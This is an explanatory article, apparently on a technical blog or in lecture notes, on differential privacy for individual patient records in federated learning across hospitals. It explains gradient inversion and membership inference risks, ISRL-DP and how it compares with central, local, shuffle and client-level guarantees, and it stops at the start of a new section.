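# Differential privacy for individual records in learning across hospitals and other institutions

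## Why records can leak from a hospital that never shares them, and what differential privacy promises

Federated learning lets several institutions train one statistical model without pooling their data. Each institution keeps its records on its own computers, uses them to compute changes to the model, and sends only those changes to a central server. Hospitals are the usual example because one hospital often has too few patients with a given condition to train a good model, and confidentiality rules make it hard to share records.

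Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one record in its input. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of a 2006 conference paper, defines it for a single database with a trusted keeper. It has since become common enough that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Federated learning needs a limit of this kind because keeping records at the institutions that hold them does not by itself keep them private.

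### One round of training

A model here is a long list of numbers, called parameters, used to turn a patient's data into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the predictions are. The gradient for a single record has one number for each parameter, showing how the loss on that record would change if that parameter moved a little.

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, use a simple version of the training round. The server sends the current parameters $w_r$ to each of $N$ hospitals. Hospital $i$ draws $K$ of its records, $x_1$ to $x_K$, computes the gradient $\nabla f$ of the loss on each, and sends back the average $g_i$. The server averages the $N$ messages and takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

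$$g_i = \frac{\nabla f(w_r, x_1) + \dots + \nabla f(w_r, x_K)}{K}, \qquad w_{r+1} = w_r - \eta\,\frac{g_1 + \dots + g_N}{N} .$$

The server then sends out the new parameters, and the process repeats, often hundreds of times. The formula above leaves out the protection in Lowy and Razaviyayn's own algorithm, where each hospital also adds random noise to $g_i$. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) describes a common variant in which each hospital trains for a while on its own before reporting, and the server gives more weight to hospitals with more data.

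No record leaves the building in either version, but personal data still might. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) examined this question in autumn 2022, when Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart failure patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. IMY's summary of March 2023 concluded that either party could extract personal data from the other's contribution, "albeit cumbersome", and that the exchange therefore counted as disclosure. This was a serious obstacle because patient data in Sweden are generally secret, and the partners did not extend the project. IMY added that other forms of federated learning might lead to a different conclusion.

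### How an update gives a record away

Suppose the hospital trains a logistic regression, a small model that multiplies each of a patient's measurements $x$ by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability $p$ of readmission. Let $y$ be 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 if not. For this patient, the gradient for the weights is $(p-y)x$ and the gradient for the constant is $p-y$. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to recover $x$, which contains the patient's age, blood pressure, and every other input to the model.

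That works when the update comes from a single patient. With $K = 100$, the hospital sends the average of a hundred such vectors, and division cannot separate them. But someone who already knows the other 99 records can calculate their contribution to the average and subtract it. The remainder comes from a single patient, so the same method works again.

Deep networks rarely allow anything so neat, so attackers search instead. In gradient inversion the attacker, who has the model because the server sends it out, makes up a record (pure noise will do), computes the gradient that this record would have produced, and compares it with the gradient $g$ that the hospital sent. The attacker then alters the made-up record in whichever direction shrinks the mismatch, and repeats this thousands of times:

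$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla f(w, x),\, g\big),$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance between gradients. If only one plausible record fits, the search can end up close to it. If many quite different records produce nearly the same gradient, it probably won't.

There is some dispute about how often this succeeds outside a demonstration. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested it on image models under conditions that favored the attacker. The attacking server follows the protocol but inspects everything it receives. It has the correct labels, and each update it sees comes from one training step and usually from one image. The researchers also chose target images that were easy to attack.

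Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their internal signals. A batch normalization layer computes the scale from the images it is processing when in training mode, but uses stored values in inference mode.

| Model and images | How the participant computes the update | Recognizable reconstruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, 224×224 photographs | one image | partial |
| Swin-T, same photographs | two images | no |
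| SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T, ConvNeXt-T, same photographs | one image | no |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to 32×32 images | one image | yes |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T, ConvNeXt-T, adapted to 32×32 images | one image | no |
| ResNet-18 with normalization before each convolution, 32×32 images | 16 images, training mode | yes |
| ResNet-18 with normalization after each convolution, 32×32 images | 16 images, training mode | no |
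| The same ResNet-18 | inference mode | yes |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | one image, training mode | no |
| YOLOv8-nano | one image, inference mode | faint |
| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | one image, either mode | no |

The attack worked on the older ResNet-18 with 16 images per update, so the second row doesn't show that two images are enough protection. How the network normalizes seems to matter more. When the scale depends on the current input, the gradient depends on the unknown image in a more complicated way, which leaves the search without a clear direction. Using stored values removes this complication. Valadi and colleagues point out that this is only a pattern across the tested models, since RetinaNet resisted the attack even with stored values.

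A hospital can also help the attacker by sending its batch normalization statistics along with the gradient. These are running averages that, by default, give 90% weight to the server's previous value and 10% to the new batch. The server knows its previous value, so it can recover the exact average for the hospital's batch by subtracting nine times the old value from ten times the new one. On the vulnerable ResNet-18, using these recovered averages raised the similarity between reconstruction and original from 0.030 to 0.054, where 1 would be a perfect copy. Both scores are low, but the score does not separate good reconstructions from bad ones well, so the researchers judged success partly by eye.

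Those statistics are a particular concern for medical images. Jiang and colleagues note that scans within one dataset resemble each other more than photographs do, which makes the statistics steadier and more useful to an attacker. They also say that starting from a pretrained model increases the leakage, while taking several local training steps before each report obscures the gradient and weakens the attack.

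Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern image models in ordinary training. That seems right for the settings they tested, but the conclusion doesn't extend to hospitals. They tried one target image per setting and left out attackers who use a generative model of what the images should look like. They also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. They did not test tables of patient data, such as those in the Swedish project.

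Attack research has meanwhile continued in the directions that the feasibility tests excluded. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) lists work with generative models, large batches and leakage that builds up over many rounds. However, the server in the feasibility tests saw each participant's update separately and without noise, which is the worst case for privacy. So a hospital training a large modern image model in the ordinary way probably need not expect an honest but curious server to reconstruct its scans, but a hospital training a small model on small images or tabular data should not assume the same.

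### Finding out who was in the data

An attacker may try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, without trying to recover the whole record. This is called membership inference. If the training data come from a cohort of heart failure patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have been diagnosed with heart failure.

The attack works because a model usually fits the records it trained on better than it fits new ones. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the classic method, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker trains "shadow" models on their own data, measures how confident those models are on training examples and on other examples, and trains a classifier to tell the two patterns apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the real model. Yeom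 and colleagues showed in 2018 that the gap between a model's performance on training records and on new ones limits how well such an attack can work. This gap tends to be large when a hospital's cohort is small.

A server in federated learning has more information than someone who can only query the finished model. It has access to the model's parameters in every round, and a record the model has already trained on changes them only slightly, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains. *United We Defend* (2026) reports that attacks that track a record's loss over many rounds outperform attacks on the updates themselves.

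Averaging over many patients protects each one less than people might expect. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of genome studies that published only how common each genetic variant was among the patients. A statistical technique from forensic DNA work could determine from those frequencies whether a particular person was in the patient group. A hospital's averaged gradient is also a long list of averages over patients, and the hospital sends a new one every round. Testing individual attacks can't show that the records are safe, because a better attack may succeed where those failed. Differential privacy limits all attacks, including ones nobody has tried.

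### The definition

Take two adjacent datasets, $X$ and $X'$, that are identical except that one record has a different value in $X'$. A randomized algorithm $A$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(X)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(X')\in S] + \delta .$$

- $A$ is the whole procedure from records to output. For a hospital in federated training, Lowy and Razaviyayn take the output to be every message the hospital sends.
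- $\Pr$ refers only to the random choices inside $A$. It involves no assumption about how patients are distributed or what the attacker knows. An algorithm without randomness can meet the definition only by ignoring the data.
- $S$ is any collection of outputs, for instance "all the updates that would make this attacker conclude that Alice was a patient".
- $\varepsilon$ sets the factor by which the probability of $S$ may differ between the two datasets. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, for ε = 1 about 2.7, and for ε = 8 about 2,981.
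- $\delta$ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit.

The inequality must also hold with $X$ and $X'$ swapped, so no output can be much more likely under one dataset than under the other.

Differential privacy limits the ratio of the two probabilities, although limiting their difference would be simpler. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows that a limit on the difference alone is either useless or unsafe. Suppose the dataset has $n$ records, and changing one record may shift the probability of any output by less than $1/(2n)$. Then changing all the records, one after another, shifts the probability by at most a half, so at least half the time the output in effect has nothing to do with the data.

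Suppose a rule limits only the difference that one patient's record can make to the probability of any output. If that limit is $1/(2n)$ or more, where $n$ is the number of patients, the rule permits an algorithm that, with probability one half, publishes a randomly chosen patient's record in full, because each patient's chance of exposure is only $1/(2n)$. Limiting the ratio of the probabilities rules this algorithm out. Alice's record has some chance of appearing if it is in the data and no chance if it is not, and no finite $ε$ allows that.

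The same example shows why δ has to be small. An algorithm that publishes a random record with probability $q$ satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = $q/n$. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, δ = 0.00001 would allow an algorithm that publishes a patient's record one time in ten. Nobody would build such an algorithm on purpose, and the noise that real systems add does not fail this way, but the definition alone rules it out only if δ is far below $1/n$.

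### What an attacker can conclude

Set δ = 0 and imagine an attacker who knows every record in the hospital except one, and has narrowed that one down to two possible values. The attacker is choosing between two adjacent datasets. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing an output $y$ are the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier $y$ is under one dataset than under the other:

$$\frac{\Pr[X \mid y]}{\Pr[X' \mid y]} = \frac{\Pr[A(X)=y]}{\Pr[A(X')=y]}\cdot\frac{\Pr[X]}{\Pr[X']} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Pr[X]}{\Pr[X']} .$$

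If the attacker starts at even odds, their certainty can reach at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) writes this bound in the equivalent form $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) shows that the same calculation works for any other starting odds.

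| ε | Largest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 0.1 the attacker learns almost nothing, but at ε = 8 the guarantee is so weak that a 1% suspicion could become near certainty. These figures are upper limits for an attacker who knows everything else in the database. Real attackers know less and use imperfect methods, but anyone who relies on ε = 8 is depending on those weaknesses rather than on the mathematical guarantee.

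If an attacker was 95% sure before the release and is 95.2% sure afterwards, almost none of that confidence comes from the release. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore argues that a data holder should look at the change in belief rather than its final level.

An equivalent form of the guarantee uses error rates, which suits membership inference. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Wasserman and Zhou that any test that wrongly flags a fraction α of non-members can correctly flag at most $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha$ of the members. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members.

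When δ is above zero, all of this still holds approximately. Vadhan describes (ε, δ)-privacy as meaning that the plain ε guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Four properties

If the hospital's messages are differentially private, so is anything that others compute from them without going back to the records. This property is called post-processing. It holds because any set of later results corresponds to a set of possible messages, and the inequality already covers every such set. The server can therefore average the messages and broadcast, publish or sell the model without weakening the guarantee for the hospital's records.

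Privacy losses add up, a property called composition. Probabilities of independent random steps multiply, so the ratios multiply too, and $e^{\varepsilon_1}\cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$. A hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 each give at most ε = 10 in total, and the δs add in the same way. This holds even when each round depends on the results of earlier ones, as in training. Likewise, if a patient's data sit in two hospitals and each runs its own ε-private analysis, the two results together are 2ε-private for that patient.

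Adding up the ε of each round often overstates the total privacy loss, because some outputs are evidence for $X$ and others for $X'$, and the evidence partly cancels. With a slightly larger δ, the total ε for $k$ rounds that each have a small ε grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Most of the practical value of differential privacy in machine learning depends on this slower growth.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of records grows. Two datasets that differ in $k$ records are separated by $k$ single-record changes. Each change multiplies the bound on the ratio of output probabilities by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so for the group ε becomes $k\varepsilon$, and δ grows to at most $k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$. For a patient with five scans in the data, ε = 1 per scan becomes ε = 5 for the patient, and δ can grow about 740-fold.

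The Gaussian mechanism is the standard way to meet the definition in training: compute the true answer and add random noise from a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ in proportion to Δ, the most that one record can change the answer. Noise on that scale hides the change because either dataset could easily have produced the same noisy result. If the true answers under $X$ and $X'$ differ by Δ and the noise happens to be $z$, the logarithm of the probability ratio is

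$$\frac{z\Delta}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

This has no upper limit, since $z$ can in principle be as large as you like. That is why Gaussian noise never gives δ = 0: δ covers the rare large draws. (Noise from the Laplace distribution, which Dwork and colleagues use, keeps the ratio bounded everywhere and needs no δ.)

Suppose a hospital wants to release the share of its 1,000 heart failure patients who came back within 30 days. One record can change that share by at most 0.001, so Δ = 0.001. Let σ be five times that, or half a percentage point. The logarithm above then averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it exceeds 1 only when the noise is more than about 4.9 standard deviations from zero, which happens less than once in a million releases. The published share is typically off by about half a percentage point, and every patient has a guarantee of ε = 1 with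 δ below one in a million. The same principle applies to a gradient, which is a vector of many numbers, but nothing limits in advance how much one record can change it, so training needs an extra step to impose a limit.

### What it leaves open

Hospitals train a model to learn general facts about health. Suppose theirs shows that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer who knows that Alice smokes can then infer something about her health, and may raise her premium. Dwork and Roth accept that the study may have harmed the smoker, but say it did not leak the smoker's information, because the conclusion would have been the same whether or not that person took part.

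The insurer's belief about Alice may change a lot however small ε is, whereas belief in the table of certainties barely changes at small ε. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) discusses this apparent conflict, which arises because the insurer and the attacker in the table start with different knowledge. The attacker has every other record, so they can already see the link between smoking and cancer and have only Alice's own record left to learn. The insurer doesn't have those records, so it learns about the population.

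For both attackers, we can compare what the attacker believes after seeing the real output with what they would have believed had Alice's record been replaced. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) proves that under ε-differential privacy, the probabilities these two beliefs assign to any event differ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, whatever the attacker already knew. This limit is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1 and 1.72 for ε = 1. Since probabilities can never differ by more than 1, this particular bound is uninformative at ε = 1.

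Differential privacy limits how much any one patient's record can affect the output, which also rules out some uses of hospital data. Vadhan gives the example of searching a dataset for a candidate for a drug trial. The useful answer is one particular patient, and it has to change when that patient's record does.

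## Choosing the guarantee: whom the patients must trust

Differential privacy compares the outputs of a procedure on two datasets that differ in one place. Applying it to federated training requires deciding what the output is and what counts as one difference. The output could be the finished model or every message a hospital sends during training. The difference could be one patient's record or a hospital's entire dataset. These choices determine which parties the patients still have to trust.

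Lowy and Razaviyayn define a form of differential privacy in which the output is all the messages and the datasets compared differ in one record. They call it inter-silo record-level differential privacy (ISRL-DP). A silo is an institution that holds many people's records, such as a hospital, bank or school.

### The definition

Suppose $N$ hospitals train together for $R$ rounds, and hospital $i$ holds a dataset $X_i$ of $n$ records. In round $r$ the hospital sends the message

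$$Z_r^{(i)} = \mathcal{R}_r^{(i)}\big(Z_{1:r-1},\, X_i\big),$$

where $Z_{1:r-1}$ stands for all the messages that all the hospitals sent in earlier rounds. The function $\mathcal{R}_r^{(i)}$ is the hospital's randomizer: whatever program turns its records and the past messages into a new message, coin flips included. In the simple training round described earlier, the randomizer draws $K$ records, averages their gradients at the current parameters, and adds noise. The current parameters don't need a symbol of their own because the server computes them from past messages. A hospital that is offline in some round sends an empty message.

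The hospital's transcript is the list of everything it sends, $T_i = (Z_1^{(i)}, \dots, Z_R^{(i)})$. Two datasets $X_i$ and $X_i'$ are adjacent if they have the same number of records and differ in the value of at most one. Training is (ε, δ)-ISRL-DP if, for every hospital $i$, every adjacent pair and every set $S$ of possible transcripts,

$$\Pr[T_i \in S \mid X_i] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T_i \in S \mid X_i'] + \delta ,$$

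whatever fixed values the other hospitals' messages and data take.

That last condition makes the guarantee independent of how the other hospitals behave and what they know. The inequality holds even if they pool all their records with the server's logs to work out what is in $X_i$. Lowy and Razaviyayn also assume that a randomizer sees only its own hospital's records and the past messages, so no hospital can look at another's data directly.

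Replacing a record leaves the number of records $n$ unchanged, so a hospital can announce $n$ without using any of its privacy budget. Servers that give more weight to larger hospitals need this number.

The inequality covers the whole transcript because the server receives every message, and an eavesdropper might too. A guarantee for the finished model alone would not protect those messages, and even a single averaged gradient can reveal a record. Protecting the transcript also protects the finished model, since anyone with the messages can compute the model. A separate guarantee for each message would be too weak because privacy losses add up over the rounds, so in ISRL-DP ε bounds the total loss.

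Ordinary training without noise fails the test, even though the hospital picks its $K$ records at random. With $K = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$, Alice's record is in the batch one time in ten, and when it is, usually no batch without it could produce the same average. So even for a single round, the inequality can hold only if δ is at least about 0.1.

### Messages that depend on earlier messages

Alice's record affects her hospital's first message, which changes the shared model. The new model changes what the other hospitals send, and their messages affect what Alice's hospital sends next. Her record therefore influences her hospital's second message both directly and through the other hospitals' replies. The privacy accounting may seem to miss the indirect influence.

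It doesn't, and the case δ = 0 shows why. Let $z$ be one complete exchange of messages among all the hospitals. Its probability is a product with one factor for each hospital in each round, namely the probability of that hospital's message given the messages before it. Now change Alice's record. The factors of the other hospitals stay the same, because they depend only on those hospitals' own data and on past messages, which are already part of $z$. They cancel in the ratio:

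$$\frac{\Pr[z \mid X_i]}{\Pr[z \mid X_i']} = \prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{\Pr\big[\mathcal{R}_r^{(i)}(z_{1:r-1}, X_i) = z_r^{(i)}\big]}{\Pr\big[\mathcal{R}_r^{(i)}(z_{1:r-1}, X_i') = z_r^{(i)}\big]} .$$

If the randomizer in round $r$ is $\varepsilon_r$-private for every possible past, the product is at most $e^{\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_R}$. This bound holds whatever the replies are, even if someone designed them to draw out Alice's record.

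When δ is above zero, considering only messages fixed in advance can miss attacks by a server that chooses its messages after seeing the hospital's. A badly designed hospital program might send a random six-digit number in round 1 and then, in round 2, send all its records if the incoming message repeats that number. Any message fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the program satisfies the definition, read literally, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. But a server that sends the number back gets every record.

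Another wording, in *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024), fixes only the other silos' data, so their messages can change in response as the protocol prescribes. This excludes the six-digit program if the protocol has the server return the number. It doesn't help against a dishonest server that returns the number when the protocol doesn't call for it.

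Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, study a stricter condition called interactive differential privacy. It requires the inequality to hold for every strategy an adversary might use to choose its next message based on what it has already seen. They point out that requiring this of each of $m$ parties amounts to protecting each one against a malicious coalition of the other $m-1$.

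This stricter condition is appropriate if the server might depart from the protocol. Standard training algorithms can meet it without extra work if the hospital adds enough noise in every round for any parameters the server could send. If the hospital chooses the amount of noise on the assumption that the server will send sensible parameters, the guarantee holds only when the server does so.

### Comparing the parties that patients must trust

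The main alternatives to ISRL-DP differ in where noise is added and what is hidden. Under local differential privacy, each person randomizes their own data before giving it to anyone. In the shuffle model, the hospitals add some noise and send their messages through an intermediary, the shuffler, which mixes them so that the server can't tell which hospital sent which message. Central differential privacy covers only the finished model, so the server may see raw updates. Client-level differential privacy, which many papers call user-level, also covers the finished model but hides a participant's whole dataset.

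Lowy and Razaviyayn compare these notions from the point of view of a person whose data a hospital holds.

| Guarantee | Trust own hospital? | Trust a shuffler? | Trust the server and other hospitals? | What must stay almost the same | When what changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | no | no | no | what each person hands over | that person's data |
| ISRL-DP | yes | no | no | everything a hospital sends | one of its records |
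| Shuffle | yes | yes | no | the shuffled messages | one record in any hospital |
| Central | yes | yes | yes | the finished model | one record in any hospital |
| Client-level | yes | yes | yes | the finished model | one hospital's whole dataset |

Patients can't rely on a shuffler alone, because mixing up messages doesn't create differential privacy. The messages must already have at least weak ISRL-DP protection when they reach the shuffler.

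The table slightly understates the protection that central and client-level privacy can offer. Patients must trust the other hospitals if the guarantee covers only the finished model, because those hospitals also receive the earlier versions during training. But a server can add noise before every broadcast, and the guarantee can cover all the broadcasts. The other hospitals then see only protected models, and the server is the only outside party that patients must trust. A claim of "central" privacy may refer to either guarantee, so readers should check which.

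### When ISRL-DP is the right choice, and when it isn't

Most patients already trust their own hospital with accurate data, with good reason. Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn (2022) observe in *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* that people want their doctor to see their real test results so that they get the best care. Under local differential privacy, a patient would give the hospital a deliberately distorted blood test result. The distortion would also make the model much less accurate, and it would protect the patient from an institution that needs the true value anyway.

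Patients usually have no relationship with a hospital in another city or with the company that runs the server, and ISRL-DP does not require them to trust either. Each hospital adds its own noise before it sends anything out, and can check that noise without anyone else's cooperation. In the Swedish heart failure project, the regulator objected to what one partner could extract from the other's contribution. Central differential privacy does not address that problem. ISRL-DP sets a numerical limit on what the partner could learn about any one patient's record, though a regulator may or may not accept that limit.

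*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why client-level privacy suits hospitals badly, even though it protects more data at once. Privacy law usually concerns the people in the records, while a hospital's participation may be public, sometimes because the law requires it. Client-level methods also tend to set one privacy target for all hospitals, although hospitals in different states may face different rules. Under ISRL-DP, each hospital can have its own ε and δ.

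Having few hospitals also makes it harder to hide one hospital's whole contribution. In an average over seven hospitals, the noise has to mask up to a seventh of the result, compared with a millionth for a million phones. Phone networks can also pick a random subset of phones for each round, which strengthens the guarantee because nobody knows which phones took part. Hospitals typically don't get this benefit because they all take part in every round.

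For phones, unlike hospitals, client-level privacy protects the right unit. A phone holds many records of one person, such as text messages, and hiding one message helps little if the rest remain exposed. If the phone's owner doesn't trust the server, the phone can add the noise itself and treat everything it holds as a single record.

Some groups of hospitals have a server they can trust. For instance, a national health agency might already lawfully hold the same records. Central differential privacy is then the better choice, because it gives patients the same kind of protection against readers of the published model with less noise. It can always be at least as accurate as ISRL-DP because, as Vadhan notes, a trusted party could simulate the entire exchange between the hospitals and publish only the result.

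ISRL-DP also doesn't limit what a hospital's own staff can see or what a thief can take from its computers. It doesn't hide facts about the hospital as a whole either. If a hospital's death rate after surgery is unusually high, its updates may reveal this, because the rate reflects hundreds of records and hardly depends on any one of them. A hospital that wants to keep such a fact from its competitors needs client-level protection for its messages as well as for the model.

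### Which guarantees imply which

**ISRL-DP implies central differential privacy with the same ε and δ.** If two versions of the hospitals' combined data differ in one record, they differ only in the data of the hospital that holds that record, say hospital $i$.

For δ = 0, the result follows from the product formula above. The other hospitals' factors cancel, so the probability of the complete exchange changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The server computes the finished model from that exchange, and post-processing can't weaken the guarantee.

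When δ is above zero, the server and the other hospitals can be treated as a single adversary that follows the protocol. The condition in Vadhan and Wang's version constrains everything this adversary sees, which is enough for it to compute the finished model.

If each hospital provides privacy at ε = 1, central privacy also holds at ε = 1, however many hospitals take part, because changing one record changes the data of only one hospital. If the hospitals have different budgets, Liu and colleagues note that the largest ε and the largest δ apply to the combined dataset. These guarantees cover single records, so a patient with records in two hospitals has less protection.

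**Central differential privacy does not imply ISRL-DP.** If every hospital sends its exact gradients, and the server averages them and adds enough noise before updating the model, the finished model can satisfy central privacy with a small ε. But the hospitals' messages contain no noise, so anyone who reads them can run the attacks from the previous section. This protocol does not satisfy ISRL-DP for any ε, even if a small δ is allowed.

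Client-level privacy also does not imply ISRL-DP, because the server may again be the party that adds the noise. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' statement that silo-level protection implies sample-level protection, which is true when both guarantees concern the same output. If the finished model hardly changes when a hospital's whole dataset changes, it hardly changes when one record does. Lowy and Razaviyayn, however, compare a guarantee for the finished model with a guarantee for the messages.

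**ISRL-DP implies client-level privacy only at a much larger ε.** A change to a hospital's whole dataset is a change to a group of $n$ records, so group privacy applies. Lowy and Razaviyayn therefore get client-level privacy with parameters

$$\big(n\varepsilon,\;\; n e^{(n-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\big).$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and ε = 1, the client-level ε is 1,000. The probabilities of an output may then differ by a factor of about $10^{434}$, so the guarantee gives no protection.

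A client-level ε of 1 derived from a record-level guarantee requires ε = 0.001 for each record, and δ still grows about 2,700-fold. In the earlier example of publishing the 30-day readmission rate for 1,000 patients, Laplace noise needs a scale of 0.001 (the most that one record can change the rate) divided by ε. That scale is 0.1 percentage points at ε = 1 but 100 percentage points at ε = 0.001, which would make the published rate worthless.

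Converting a per-record guarantee into one that covers all of a participant's records is more practical for phones. With 20 records on each phone, ε = 0.05 per record gives ε = 1 for all 20 together, and the noise from a very large number of phones mostly averages out. Lowy and Razaviyayn suggest this as a use of ISRL-DP when phone owners don't trust the server.

**With one record in each silo, ISRL-DP becomes local differential privacy.** If $n = 1$, replacing one record replaces the silo's entire dataset. Each silo is effectively one person who randomizes their own data before sending anything.

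**With one silo, ISRL-DP becomes central differential privacy.** If $N = 1$, a single institution holds all the data, so it can do all the training internally and send the finished model as its only message. The inequality for its transcript is then the ordinary definition from the previous section.

Real hospital networks lie between these extremes. Lowy and Razaviyayn prove that the achievable accuracy under ISRL-DP also lies between the local and central cases.

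### Silo-specific sample-level privacy

Liu and colleagues use a closely related guarantee, which they call silo-specific sample-level differential privacy. A sample is a record, and each silo $k$ picks its own $(\varepsilon_k, \delta_k)$. Each silo may end up with a personalized model, adapted to that silo during training. The definition requires silo $k$'s final model to be $(\varepsilon_k, \delta_k)$-differentially private with respect to silo $k$'s own dataset.

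This definition does not cover the messages sent during training. Liu and colleagues argue separately that their method protects these too, because each silo adds noise to its gradients and returns only the noisy update, so the server and the other silos receive nothing unprotected. Their argument is sound, but it depends on the training method. Another method could satisfy the formal definition while sending raw updates to a trusted server.

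Read literally, the definition has another gap. It limits how much hospital A's model depends on hospital A's records, but not how much hospital B's model depends on them. Hospital B's model could memorize hospital A's patients, and both hospitals would still meet the definition. The training method that Liu and colleagues use also prevents this, because hospital B receives only noisy updates.

The definition used by Liu and colleagues covers more than ISRL-DP in one respect, because it also requires the final models to be private. Suppose a hospital takes the shared model, trains it further on its own records without noise, and later lets outsiders use it. ISRL-DP held throughout because the hospital's messages during training were private, but the model that outsiders now query has no privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues include the requirement for this reason, and they mention earlier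 work that omits noise from this last step. A hospital that keeps its model strictly in-house may not care, but one that plans to share it should ask for both ISRL-DP for the messages and differential privacy for the model it releases.

### Federated differential privacy

Statisticians mostly say "federated differential privacy", and they use the term for several slightly different conditions. *The Cost of Adaptation under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies it to the transcript that each server computes from its own data, and says that it generalizes central and local differential privacy for the same reason that ISRL-DP reduces to each of them. "Server" can be confusing in this literature because it often means the institution that holds the data.

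In practice, it matters whether ε covers one round of communication or all of them. The question doesn't arise in *Optimal Federated Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Distributed Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen, 2024), because each institution sends a single message that depends only on its own data. *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) and *Optimal Cox regression under federated differential privacy* (Hung and Yu, 2025) allow many rounds.

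| Definition | What ε and δ cover | Can training use a record in several rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| ISRL-DP | all of an institution's messages | yes |
| Cai and colleagues | the institution's only message | there is only one round |
| Li and colleagues | the message in each round | no |
| Hung and Yu | the message in each round, with a separate budget for each institution | no |

Li and colleagues set a privacy budget for each round, but the same ε and δ also hold for the whole transcript, because each institution divides its records into separate batches and uses a new batch in every round. Suppose Alice's record is in the batch for round 7. The messages before round 7 don't depend on it, and the message in round 7 satisfies the inequality whatever came earlier. Her record can influence later messages only through what her hospital has already sent, and such post-processing doesn't weaken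 the guarantee.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and trains for 100 rounds at ε = 0.5 per round. If each round uses a fresh batch of 100 patients, the total is ε = 0.5. If every round used all 10,000 patients, simple addition would give ε = 50, and even tighter accounting methods would give well above 0.5. With fresh batches, however, the hospital learns from only 100 patients in each round and can't train for more rounds than it has patients. ISRL-DP permits both approaches, and one of Lowy and Razaviyayn's own algorithms uses fresh batches, going through the data only once.

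Hung and Yu specify that the division into batches must be fixed and independent of the data. If a hospital sorted its patients by age and cut the list into batches, changing Alice's age could move one patient across each of many batch boundaries. Many batches would then differ by a record, and the argument for a single round's budget would fail.

Some papers state the privacy condition only for each round. *Optimal estimation in private distributed functional data analysis* (2024), for example, requires each server's transcript in each of $T$ rounds to meet that server's $(\varepsilon_s, \delta_s)$. Ordinary training reuses the same records across rounds, so anyone who applies such a definition to it must add up the privacy loss over the rounds before comparing it with an ISRL-DP figure.

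### Earlier names for the same idea

Apart from notation, ISRL-DP is very nearly the same as an earlier definition, "multiparty differential privacy", in Vadhan's 2017 survey. That definition covers $m$ parties that each hold some rows of a dataset. When one row of one party's data changes, the inequality must hold for everything the other parties can see together. Vadhan states the definition for adversaries who follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can, and adds that the survey's protocols also withstand adversaries who break the protocol's rules.

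Machine learning researchers were also using the idea. Lowy and Razaviyayn list nine papers from 2019 and 2020 with similar or identical notions, and five of them have "local differential privacy" in the title. In those papers, "local" can mean that the institution adds the noise and patients still give it their true data. A reader who takes the word in its usual sense will wrongly think that patients don't have to trust their hospital.

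## Deciding what counts as one record and how much privacy loss to allow

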